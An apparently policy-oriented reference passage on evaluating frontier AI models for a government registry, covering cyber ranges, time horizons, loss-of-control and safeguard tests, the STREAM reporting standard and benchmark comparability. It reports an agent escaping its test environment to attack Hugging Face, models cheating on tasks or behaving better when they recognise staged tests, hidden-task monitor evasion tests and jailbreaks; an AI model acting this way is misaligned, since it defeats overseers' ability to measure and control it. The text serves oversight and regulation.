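Cyber ranges are the most informative tests now available in any of the five domains. In *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours*, Faisal (2026) reports that experts spent five months building Zero Energy, a range that imitates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. The AI Security Institute (AISI) expected it to remain unsolved for some time. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 of its completed runs, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12 of its own. The GPT-6.2 Astra result implies a true success rate of at least 78% on that network, again at 95% confidence.

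A success on a range is easy to interpret, because the model has done what officials worry about, though only against a network without human defenders. A failure is harder to interpret, because a model that fails on the range might still succeed against weaker targets. GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into Zero Energy, but it might well break into the many real networks that are less secure. A series of increasingly difficult ranges would make failures more informative, with the developer reporting the hardest range its model can solve. AISI already has the start of such a series in Zero Energy and its earlier, easier range, "The Last Ones".

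OpenAI's best models have already saturated both ranges. The ranges are still useful for testing other developers' models, which AISI expects to do (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). Nearly all the expense is in building a range. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, so a dozen runs cost roughly $2,000. This is a good reason for a government to build a range and let every developer use it. The office would have to keep the details secret, or later models could learn the solution from their training data.

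### Automated AI research

A model that speeds up AI research could shorten the time a government has to react to the next model. The best-known test of the skills involved is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. Length is measured by how long a human expert takes. METR pays skilled professionals to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and records their times. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from how long the task takes a human. A full evaluation takes about 1,000 runs and at least one to two weeks, including checks for runs in which the model cheated.

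*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled humans who had tried the same tasks.

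The report's other main finding is that these abilities are getting harder to measure. METR had already warned in May that its earlier tasks gave unreliable results above 16 hours. Longer tasks are expensive to make because people have to do them first. Having two experts each attempt 50 tasks of 32 hours would take 3,200 hours, and the result might be out of date within a year.

Much of what researchers do also has no answer that a computer can check. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also fell short of humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Models are improving at this kind of work too. METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, while models a year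 earlier were clearly below it. But METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

Several analyses suggest that officials should not treat a time horizon as a precise quantity:

- Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.
- METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which reduced the horizons of recent models by up to 20% but changed those of earlier ones less.
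- ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that systematic errors in the human times could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation.
- Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that models improve from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

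An error of up to a factor of 2.3 would put the 27-hour figure anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. At the current pace of doubling, that is about four months in either direction. Officials can tolerate this error if they are following a trend, but a law that imposed duties at 24 hours would apply to some models months too early and to others months too late.

Test tasks also differ from a company's real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) inferred time horizons from models' general benchmark scores and compared them with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are rough because METR did not measure the horizons directly. But horizons probably are shorter on real work, since OpenAI has also reported that its models do worse on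 tasks from its employees than on METR's more checkable ones.

An uplift study avoids some of these problems by measuring people's results. In METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly gave participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Each had eight hours of active work to make a fine-tuning program run faster. With Fable 5, participants took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The comparison with an earlier model directly measures what the new one adds. But the result comes from one task with an easily measured goal, which most research lacks.

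The most informative evidence comes from inside the developer. METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic and estimated that the company's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the uncertainty range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The evidence was also open to several interpretations, so officials would need help understanding it. They could still request it through a confidential registry, and they would learn more from it than from another benchmark score.

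### Loss of control

Tests for loss of control measure either what a model could do to escape oversight or what it tends to do. AISI's RepliBench tests the skills a model would need to copy itself to other computers. In SHADE-Arena, testers give a model an ordinary task and a hidden harmful one, then check whether a monitoring system catches the harmful one. Both use automated tasks, so they cost much less than a study with human participants.

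A low score on the skills needed to escape is reassuring for a while, because a model that cannot escape is safe in that respect, whatever its tendencies. That reassurance is weakening for the strongest models as they gain these skills. A model that can break into Zero Energy already has many of the skills needed to break out of a developer's network, and the OpenAI agent that attacked Hugging Face had escaped its test environment.

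Tests of tendencies can easily miss rare misbehaviour. If a model misbehaves once in 10,000 sessions, a developer that stages 1,000 scenarios has about a 90% chance of seeing no misbehaviour. If the public then uses the model for 10 million sessions, it will misbehave about 1,000 times. Some models may also behave better in tests because they recognise that the scenarios are staged. A high rate of misbehaviour is therefore a good reason to make the developer fix the model before release, but a low rate should barely change an official's view of the model.

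Records of ordinary use are likely to be more informative. A developer whose staff run a model millions of times will see rare behaviour that no test of reasonable size would catch. The developer can report how often the model bypassed a control, deceived its users or cheated on a task. Capability tests can provide some of this evidence with little extra work. METR, for example, uses automated tools and manual checks to search its runs for cheating, and several people review the suspicious ones. An office could ask every developer to do the same and report the count.

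### Safeguards

Developers often test safeguards by sending a model a fixed set of harmful requests and counting refusals, as China's rules require. This test is easy to run, and a low refusal rate is a sign of a careless developer. A high rate is much weaker evidence that the safeguard works, because attackers don't stop after one refusal. If a safeguard blocks 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Someone who finds a universal jailbreak, a general method of bypassing the safeguard, may get through almost every time.

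Red-teaming is therefore the more informative test, provided that the developer reports how hard the experts tried. A finding of no universal jailbreak could follow an afternoon's work or three months of it. If the developer reports that the red team found its first universal jailbreak after six hours, officials can ask the developer to fix that weakness and have the experts try again. Red-teaming never saturates in the usual way, because the attackers improve along with the safeguards, but each result applies only to the version that the experts attacked.

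The office also needs to know what the model can do with its safeguards off. McCaslin and colleagues point out that some developers report only results with the safeguards on, which can make a model look less dangerous than it would be after a jailbreak. A model with weak abilities does not need strong safeguards, so the safeguard results matter most for models that did well on the biological and cyber tests.

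### Whether to require particular tests

McKernon and colleagues would ask only for the results of tests already run, because they think the science is not mature enough to require particular tests. People with different aims and skills can use the same model for very different purposes, and no existing test can show that a model is safe overall. A required test could even do harm through "safety-washing", in which the public believes a model is safe because it passed a test that could not have found the danger.

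They suggest seven kinds of detail that a registry could request about each developer's tests:

- which types of evaluation the developer ran;
- the methods it used;
- the main performance figures;
- results for each question or task, where possible;
- the outcome of any red-teaming, including successful attacks;
- the risks it found and its plans to reduce them;
- any mismatch between the model's behaviour and its intended goals.

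Another objection to fixed tests is that companies can game them. Some have tried several variants of a model to get a better score on a particular benchmark, according to research that McCaslin and colleagues cite. A score that carried legal consequences would give them a stronger reason to do so. Fixed tests also become outdated quickly. A statute that named Zero Energy as the standard for dangerous hacking ability in autumn 2026 would have needed a harder test by December.

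Supporters of a common minimum set worry more about gaps. If a developer never tests for hacking ability, it has nothing to report, and the office can't tell whether the model lacks the ability or the developer didn't look. A missing result can still be evidence of danger. Suppose half the developers with a dangerous model skip the test, compared with a fifth of the others. If the office starts from a 20% probability that a model is dangerous and receives no result, it should raise its estimate to about 38%. But most of the developers who skipped the test would still have harmless models, so officials could not fairly treat them all as suspects. If the test were compulsory, the office would have a result and would not need to estimate the danger from a missing one.

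Outside testers don't reliably fill the gaps. In May 2026, METR listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models it had not published time horizons for, and said its capacity was limited.

The two sides disagree partly about timing. McKernon and colleagues would themselves require evaluations for registration once better ones exist. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes a similar progression, in which independent bodies later run tests too and regulators could eventually require more tests before a release.

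The case for waiting is weaker now than it was in 2024, but its strength depends on the domain. When a model breaks into a secure network without help, officials don't need a mature science of measurement to understand what happened. Biology seems to have more agreement than most fields about which abilities should cause concern. For loss of control and automated research, the objections still hold, and a compulsory test would probably measure the wrong thing.

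The best option is to ask for a small required core of tests, plus the results of every other relevant test the developer ran. The core could have three parts: a set of biology questions, a series of cyber ranges, and a fixed number of expert hours spent attacking the safeguards. If the number were 400 hours, every developer would report either how many hours it took to find the first universal jailbreak or that none was found. The biology questions could also form part of the cheap screening test that decides whether a model needs a full report.

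A few rules would answer most of the objections:

- The office, not the statute, chooses the tests, so that it can change them without new legislation.
- The office keeps the questions and ranges secret and replaces some of them every year.
- When the best models pass a test in every run, the office adds a harder one and keeps the old one for newer developers.
- Passing the core does not entitle a developer to say that the government considers its model safe.
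- A developer that has no results in one of the five domains must explain why.
- Developers list the tests they started and abandoned, as well as those they finished.

Under this approach, the duty to report every test gives developers a reason to run fewer tests, especially those likely to produce bad news. The core limits this problem because every developer must run at least those tests. The duty to explain a missing domain also helps, since developers would find it awkward to admit in writing that they did not test for something. But neither rule can make a reluctant developer want to investigate further, so the office should expect the optional part of the filings to vary a great deal.

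### What to ask for first

The ranking below is for a model at or near the frontier. It is based on how likely each result is to change a decision and how much it costs to get. For a small model or a new developer, the biology questions and the easiest cyber range should come first, because low scores there might make most of the other tests unnecessary.

1. Red-teaming of the safeguards against biological, chemical and cyber misuse, with a record of the hours spent. Officials already have good reason to assume that the strongest models have dangerous abilities, so the open question is whether the protections work. A bad result also points to a remedy.
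2. Cyber ranges of increasing difficulty, with safeguards off. A success is a direct demonstration, a set of runs costs little, and developers' models may still differ widely.
3. Records from internal use, covering both misbehaviour and the effect on the speed of research. No benchmark measures either well, and developers already hold much of the evidence. It ranks below the cyber ranges because officials will find it harder to interpret.
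4. A biology question benchmark. It is so cheap that every developer should run it, but at the frontier only a surprisingly low score would be news.
5. A biological uplift study. This could be the most persuasive evidence of all, but it is slow and expensive. It is worth requesting mainly when a developer's model does well on the questions and the developer still wants to release it with light safeguards.
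6. Long software tasks such as METR's. They are good for following the trend across the industry, but too imprecise to support a decision about one model.
7. Staged tests of whether a model misbehaves. The office should want to see any bad results, but a good result can't rule out rare misbehaviour, and developers will run these tests for their own purposes anyway.

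## Writing an evaluation report that an official can judge

An evaluation report has to include enough detail for someone outside the company to work out what a model's score means. A developer could accurately report to a registry office that "The model scored 62% on a virology test, below experts", but an official could not tell from that sentence how hard the test was, which version of the model took it, how many questions the model refused to answer or who the experts were.

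### Seven kinds of detail

The seven kinds of detail in the 2024 registry design by McKernon and colleagues make a reasonable first checklist. Each lets an official do something that a score alone does not.

| Detail | What an official can do with it |
|---|---|
| Types of evaluation | Notice a gap, such as no safeguard evaluation for a model that did well on hacking tests |
| Methods | Judge whether the test was hard enough, and have someone else repeat it |
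| Main performance figures, with breakdowns | See whether the average hides a high score on the most dangerous topics |
| Results for each question or task | Recalculate the score, and find the questions that the model refused or a broken tool spoiled |
| Red-teaming outcomes, including successful attacks | Check that the developer has fixed each weakness, and ask whether other models share it |
| Risks found, and plans to reduce them | Hold the developer to its plan |
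| Mismatches between behaviour and intended goals | Look for the same behaviour in later incident reports |

Results for each question are probably the most valuable item, because they let an official check the developer's summary. An unremarkable average of 62% on 300 questions, for instance, could combine an alarming 90% on the 60 questions about growing a virus with 55% on the other 240.

The list is much less specific about how well a developer must describe each item. It includes "a brief description of the methodology", and the developer decides how brief. It omits the model version, the effort put into elicitation and any comparison with human performance. A developer could complete all seven items and still not explain the 62%.

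### What STREAM requires

STREAM, the 2025 reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, is much more specific. They started from an earlier checklist for reports on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests, then revised their drafts using comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The first version covers only benchmarks of chemical and biological abilities. It has 28 criteria in six groups, but at most 23 apply to any one test because some are alternatives to each other.

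Under threat relevance, the developer describes who might misuse the model, how, and which ability they would need from it. The developer also states which scores would rule that ability in or out, and whether it chose those scores before or after the test. It must include at least one sample question and answer, with any dangerous details blacked out.

Test construction and grading has nine criteria, more than any other group. The developer gives the number of questions, the answer format, any changes to the benchmark's usual method, and the qualifications of the people who wrote the answer key. For open-ended questions, it also describes the graders. If they were people, it reports how many there were, whether they knew which answers came from a model, and how often they agreed. If the grader was another AI model, the developer names it and says whether anyone compared its marks with those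 of human experts. This comparison matters because automated graders can favour answers from models in their own family.

The criteria on elicitation cover the exact model version tested, the safeguards that were active, and the prompts, tools and computing limits. If safeguards were active, the developer must say whether the testers tried to bypass them and how hard they tried.

Under model performance, the developer reports suitable summary figures (usually the average and best scores), the number of runs and a measure of uncertainty. It also gives results under other conditions, or says that it did not test any. An invented example in the standard shows how much the conditions can affect the score. A model scores 47.3% in standard conditions and 52.6% with extra supporting software. It scores 63.7% when it also has more computing time and the best of five attempts is counted.

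The developer compares the model's performance with a human baseline and reports how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited and paid, what time limit and tools they had, and how they scored. A developer with no human comparison must explain why and offer another reference point. A smaller developer may avoid an expensive study by showing that its model scores below a stronger one already in use. However, McCaslin and colleagues warn that the models used for comparison will become more capable, so a dangerous level of ability could come to look normal.

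The developer interprets all the test results together, once, stating its conclusion, the evidence for it and the results that would have changed it. It also predicts how much better the model might perform over the next three to six months as people find new ways to use it. Finally, it says how long its staff had to consider the results before release and whether any of them disagreed, two facts that officials rarely learn any other way. A conclusion that a safety team reached in two days, with three of its eight members objecting, needs more scrutiny than a unanimous one that took two weeks.

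### How STREAM scores a report

A reviewer gives each criterion one point, half a point or nothing. Half a point requires all the information the standard lists as the minimum. A full point also requires all or most of the further details. The sentence about the virology test would earn half a point out of 20, because it gives a score.

Only information in the model's own report counts. If a benchmark's designers published expert scores in a separate paper, the developer gets no credit for them unless the report includes them. This creates some repetition, but an official does not have to search through several documents to understand one number.

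Some details, such as the method that defeated a safeguard, could help an attacker. STREAM lets the developer leave these out if it shares them with an independent body, such as a government testing institute, and includes that body's statement about them in the report. This rule suits public system cards best. In a confidential filing, the developer could give most of these details directly to the registry office and would need the independent body's statement only for material too dangerous for the office to hold.

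McCaslin and colleagues do not consider a report detailed enough for independent scrutiny unless it fully satisfies every criterion. That standard is too strict as a condition for accepting a filing, because it would treat one missing detail the same as 20. Officials would do better to ask the developer about each missing detail.

STREAM measures how well a developer reports a test, so a badly designed test can still get full marks. If a developer used ten easy questions and said so clearly, the reader would know enough to dismiss the result. McCaslin and colleagues therefore say nobody should use the standard directly to judge whether a model is safe. An office that published STREAM scores would have to repeat that warning each time, because people could easily mistake a high score for a safety rating.

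### How real reports have scored

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, graded the spring 2025 system cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two graders worked independently, and then all three settled any disagreements. They also invited the companies to object.

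None of the three reports came close to fully meeting all the applicable criteria. For its best-described test, the Claude report met 11 of 23 at least partly, and the Gemini report met 5 of 19. The o3 report met 11 of 20 for one test of laboratory procedures but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions on biological risk.

The developers could easily have provided much of the missing information. For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one of the three reports gave at least part of the required information, so each company could have improved its report by copying the others. No report met any of the other seven criteria, even partly. None included a sample question, a full account of elicitation or a clear statement of the results that would have changed its conclusion.

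Two of the cases show how a missing detail can change the meaning of a score:

- The Gemini report compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores, Gemini 2.5 Pro came out ahead of the experts on three tests and roughly level on the other three.
- OpenAI gave o3 a version of the Virology Capabilities Test in which each question had a single correct choice. Both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%, which suggested no progress. When the test's designers later used their harder format, in which a model must find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

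The grades have some limits as evidence. All three graders had helped write STREAM, and the companies had published their reports before the standard existed. Reed and colleagues also chose companies that were already among the most open, so the average developer was probably doing worse. *Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, a July 2025 comparison by the Future of Life Institute, supports this. It credited Anthropic with a high level of detail and more than ten chemical and biological evaluations, but listed none for DeepSeek's R1.

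*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) found similar results in a much larger study, which collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. Of these results, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting that another tester would need to repeat the test, and 95.6% lacked the limit on the length of the model's answers. For 180 combinations of model and benchmark, the study had results from both the developer and an outsider. The developers reported none of the basic settings, while the outsiders reported an average of 16.6% of them.

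Reuel and colleagues also found that the median benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation they looked for. That figure probably makes evaluators look worse than they are. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching record in the database that supplied much of the documentation, so some gaps may come from the database.

### Other domains and other kinds of test

McCaslin and colleagues expected STREAM to be fairly easy to extend to subjects such as cybersecurity, but no such version seems to have appeared. Officials who want a standard for other domains can borrow from two broader guides. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, published a draft of one, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, in January 2026. NIST describes it as voluntary guidance for the technical staff of developers, deployers and outside testers.

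The other guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), which brings together nine countries and the EU. It tells testers to state the purpose of an evaluation before they run it and again when they report the results. If they adjust the test, they should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the score. The guide does not cover red-teaming, human uplift studies, tests of how a model tends to behave or the interpretation of results, and it refers readers elsewhere for problems specific to testing agents. A registry office would therefore need other rules for the majority of the evaluations that matter most for frontier models.

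For red-teaming, the best starting point is *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry, 2024), the Future of Life Institute's advice to the Bureau of Industry and Security about its proposed quarterly survey. Chaudhry recommends anonymous profiles of the red-teamers, with their field, years of experience, type of employer and any conflicts of interest. If none of the people who tested whether a model would help with biological weapons was a biologist, their failure to find such help is poor evidence that the model can't give it.

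Chaudhry also wants developers to report odd results they would normally discard, along with the raw data or at least the range of results. This is sensible for severe risks. If a model gives useless advice 99 times and a working recipe once, its average looks reassuring, but an official needs to know about the recipe.

For human uplift studies, McCaslin and colleagues point to the reporting rules for clinical trials, such as the CONSORT guidelines. They also interviewed people who had run such studies, and they recommend that developers explain how they chose the task. Researchers may have to replace a dangerous virus with a harmless one, or run a study for days when a real plot would take months. The reader needs to know about these compromises to judge whether the result applies to a real threat.

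Reports on long agent tasks, such as attacks on a simulated network, need a few more facts. STREAM already mentions some of them, including the tools, the surrounding software and the definition of success. An official should also ask for the time and computing budget, any human help and any differences between the test environment and a real target.

### The one-line claim as a full entry

The table expands the claim about the virology test into a full entry. The figures are invented, but a developer that had run the test carefully would have a real figure for each.

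| Subject | Entry | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | A person with a science degree but no laboratory experience wants help with failed experiments on a known virus | That the test was about general biology |
| Version | Checkpoint of 3 March, identical to the model released on 24 March | That an earlier, weaker version took the test |
| Questions | All 300 in a private test, with five statements each; the model must pick every true statement and no false one | That the developer chose a convenient subset, or that lucky guesses explain the score (random answers would earn about 3%) |
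| Sample | One question of average difficulty, with the name of the virus removed | That the questions were trivial |
| Answer key | Two virologists wrote it and two others checked it | That one person's mistakes distorted the score |
| Safeguards | Tests with safeguards on and off; with them on, the model refused 45 questions, which counted as wrong | That the model did not know the answers it withheld |
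| Elicitation | Web search, a limit of 32,000 tokens per answer, and the best of six prompts tried on separate practice questions | That a poor prompt or a tight limit held the model back |
| Result | 62% with safeguards on (95% confidence interval 57% to 67%) and 74% with them off (69% to 79%), over five full runs each | That the score came from one unusual run |
| Experts | 30 virologists with doctorates averaged 66%; each had eight hours for 60 random questions, with web search, no AI and a bonus for high scores | That the experts were unqualified, rushed or careless |
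| Thresholds | Sent to a government testing body on 1 February: with safeguards off, a score below 45% would rule the ability out, and a score above the expert average would require the strictest safeguards and an uplift study | That the developer set its standard after seeing the score |
| Conclusion | The model may give expert-level advice on failed experiments, so the developer applied its strictest safeguards and will finish an uplift study by 30 June | That the developer ignored the result |
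| Limitation | The test used written questions only | That the score proves a novice could do the laboratory work |

The original sentence was accurate but badly misleading. The 62% came from a model that refused 15% of the questions, and even that score was too close to the experts' 66% to show that the model was worse. With its safeguards off, the model probably did better than the experts. An official who read only the sentence might have taken no further action, but the full entry would lead them to ask how well the safeguards work, because a person who got past them could receive very good advice.

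Results for each question would also show how well the model did on the 45 questions it refused with the safeguards on. If it answered the other 255 equally well in both conditions, it got 36 of those 45 (80%) right once the safeguards were off, compared with 73% of the rest. In that case, the safeguards were blocking answers to questions the model was better at.

The entry also needs a plain summary at the top, because many readers will not be specialists. Reuel and colleagues interviewed policy officials and advisers, all of whom wanted clear conclusions from evaluation results. The summary view in their tool states what a benchmark measures, its main caveat and its intended use. For this entry, two sentences would be enough: "With its safeguards off, the model answered questions about failed virology experiments about as well as trained virologists, and probably better. The test does not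 show whether a beginner could carry out the work."

### Signs of a weak report

A report that gives only the product's name probably hides a problem with the version tested. Developers often test several versions before release, and early ones can be much weaker than the final model. A date or checkpoint label is enough to identify the version. SecureBio, an outside evaluator, reported that it had tested the more recent of two pre-release checkpoints at a named reasoning setting. With that information, an official can ask how the checkpoint differs from the model on sale.

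It can be hard to spot a capability test that was run with the safeguards on. Two signs are a low score with no count of refusals and a new model that scores worse than its predecessor on a test of knowledge. The official should also ask for results with the safeguards off, but should not assume that these will be higher. McCaslin and colleagues report that OpenAI's o1 scored higher with its safeguards than without them on two chemical and biological tests, perhaps because the training that removed the safeguards also damaged the model. The higher of the two scores is the safer estimate of what the model can do.

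The most serious fault is failing to state what result would have changed the conclusion, because this suggests that the test had no influence on the decision. An official can check for this by covering up the score and reading the conclusion. "The model offers some help but does not significantly increase risk" would fit a score of 40% as well as one of 80%. Reed and colleagues note that OpenAI sets thresholds internally and that Anthropic publishes one for each benchmark, but they found no public account of how the results together would have led to a different judgement.

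Some reports also have headings that cover more than the tests do. A section on chemical and biological weapons may contain only biological tests. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute noted that Anthropic had run no evaluations of chemical risk on Claude Sonnet 4.5. An official can find this kind of gap in a few minutes by listing each named risk beside the tests that address it.

Vague accounts of elicitation are common too. A reader learns almost nothing from "We used custom fine-tuning" without the type of data and the method. Developers should also report how many test setups they tried. In a capability test, they should report the setup that brought out the most ability, but in a safeguard or alignment evaluation, reporting only the best result would let a developer try ten setups and pick the one in which the model behaved best.

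Finally, a chart may compare new scores with old ones that came from a different grader or set of questions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Update* warns that scores from earlier system cards are generally not directly comparable with its latest results, because graders, datasets and policies change. A report that shows progress over time should therefore say whether the developer retested the older models.

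### The cost of writing reports

Developers already write system cards under severe time pressure, and a registry that made them start again on a new form would waste effort. Reuel and colleagues argue that new forms and checklists duplicate work and that few organisations have adopted this kind of documentation. Their system fills in most of its fields from existing sources and accepts incomplete records.

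McCaslin and colleagues are more optimistic about checklists. They tried to add little to the work of running a rigorous evaluation, and they found that a few sentences were enough for many of the criteria. They also provide a three-page template, which they hope might save developers time. That is plausible for a team with good records, which can mostly copy from them, but a team with poor records will take longer to complete the template.

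The items that take a lot of work are the ones that require more testing, such as a human baseline or a check on an automated grader. STREAM allows developers to say that they did not do these things and explain why. A registry office should allow the same, because this disclosure takes almost no effort and helps the official judge how far to trust the score.

Suppose a developer reports 12 tests and each entry takes one person two days to write and check. The first report would take 24 working days, or about 190 hours. That is substantial work, but less than the roughly 330 hours a year that the proposed federal survey would have required from each company. Later reports would take less time. In the virology entry, the threat, questions, sample, answer key, experts, thresholds and limitation could stay the same for the next model, so the developer would need to rewrite only five of the 12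 rows.

A registry office can reduce the work further in several ways:

- It accepts the system card as the main document and asks only for a confidential annex with whatever the card leaves out.
- It writes the description of each required test once, including the questions and expert scores, so that developers report only what they did differently.
- It accepts the log files that testing software produces. These can record settings such as the limit on answer length, which is among the details most often missing from published results.
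- It agrees on a common format with other governments. A signatory to the EU's Code already has to describe its elicitation and supply sample answers in its Model Report. IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use* offers a similar shortcut for risks from internal use, with one standard meant to satisfy three regulatory frameworks.

The office could also ask for the entry in two parts. Before the test, the developer would file the threat, the questions, the planned elicitation and the thresholds. Afterwards it would add the version tested, the scores and the conclusion. This would take hardly any extra work, and it would leave less writing for the days before release. The office would also have a dated record of which results the developer had said would change its mind.

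## Comparing results from different developers

Two evaluation reports can both be complete and still contain scores that an official should not compare. An example from November 2026 involves ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation. The games have no instructions, so a model has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, but only with a test setup adapted to OpenAI's models, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). On the standard setup, which is the same for every developer, it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted that month. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), which is about nine points more than Astra.

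An official who looked up the two models on ARC Prize's *Results* page would see them ranked in the opposite order. The page lists 100% for GPT-6.2 and 97.72% for Fable 5.2. It gives only one figure per model and doesn't label the setup. Fable's figure is so far above 79% that it presumably comes from an adapted setup too.

The same list could mislead an official about the pace of progress. It has GPT-5.6 at 7.78% in July and GPT-6 at 99.95% in September, an apparent rise of 92 points in eight weeks. But GPT-6 Astra scored only 62.7% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, so about 37 points of the rise came from the change of setup. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* made a similar complaint about how OpenAI publicised the higher score. ("Harness" is the industry's word for most of what this reference calls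 the test setup.)

### Test setup

ARC Prize's standard setup lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep during a game. The adapted setup also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) shows how much this seemingly minor difference can affect a score. On the standard setup, GPT-5.6 Sol lost its private reasoning after every move, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record of play passed 175,000 characters, the setup also deleted the oldest messages. When OpenAI changed both settings, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output.

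An outside team got a much higher score from GPT-5.6 Sol. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 95.35% on the public games. In the team's setup, the model writes the rules of each game as a computer program, checks the program against what happens on screen, and uses it to plan. The scores of 13%, 38% and 95% all came from the same model weights.

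### Elicitation effort and computing budget

Most frontier models have an effort setting that controls how much they reason before answering, and raising it is one of the simplest forms of elicitation. GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% on ARC-AGI-3's standard setup at low effort and 62.7% at maximum effort. On the adapted setup, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting, even with reasoning turned off. The effect of the effort setting therefore depends on the setup, so an official cannot correct for differences in effort by adding a fixed number of points.

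Changing how much models reason can also reverse their ranking. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. On its strictest measure, which requires a right answer every time, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 92.4% and the older GPT-6 Astra scored 83.4% when both reasoned at length. At low effort, the older model's score fell by only 2.5 points, to about 81%, while the newer model's fell by at least 18 points, to about 74% or less.

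The names of the reasoning settings are little help in comparing models from different developers. Kelly and colleagues ran OpenAI's models at "xhigh", Anthropic's at "max" and Google's at "high" or "xhigh", and nobody has shown that these are equivalent. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 204 reasoning tokens per answer and Google's Gemini 4 Neon averaged 9,852, but each company counts tokens differently.

Other kinds of elicitation are even harder to compare, because developers say little about them. None of the three system cards that Reed and colleagues graded had a full account of elicitation. One developer might spend three weeks on prompts and tools and another a day, yet their reports could look much the same.

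Outside testers also run short of time. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, but it was tested at only one effort setting because the testing window was short. A higher setting added 2.1 points on the older ARC-AGI-2, so 30.2% may not have been the best score the model could reach on ARC-AGI-3.

A larger computing budget can raise a model's score, as better elicitation can. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that o3 scored 75.7% on the first ARC-AGI benchmark within a $10,000 limit, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. The gain is about 1.6 points for each doubling. A spending cap makes scores easier to compare, but it can hide what a model can do for someone with more money. In July 2026, ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* showed only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run. Every GPT-6 Astra run on ARC-AGI-3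 that September cost more than $17,000, so the July rule would have excluded the record scores.

A registry office should ask developers for the score at two or more budgets. For a hacking test, one budget could match what a small criminal group might spend and another what a foreign government might.

### Number of attempts

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of success on each attempt at any task. Its score is 83% (1 − 0.7^5) if one success in five independent attempts is enough, and about 0.2% (0.3^5) if all five must succeed.

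The official can't use these formulas to convert one filed score into another, because they hold only if every task is equally hard for the model. A different model that always solves 30% of the tasks and never solves the rest would score 30% on a single attempt, and also when any one success in five attempts counts. Two developers could therefore file identical single-attempt scores for models whose five-attempt scores differ by 53 points.

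*Humanity's First Exam* shows how much this matters with real models. Its 544 questions come in 136 families, each with four versions of the same simple problem. Every model answered every question six times. From these answers, Kelly and colleagues estimated how often a model that answered each version in a family four times would get at least one of the 16 answers right, and how often it would get all 16 right.

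| What counts as success | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of 16 answers in a family | 100% | 99.3% | 0.7 points |
| A single answer | 97.8% | 91.2% | 6.6 points |
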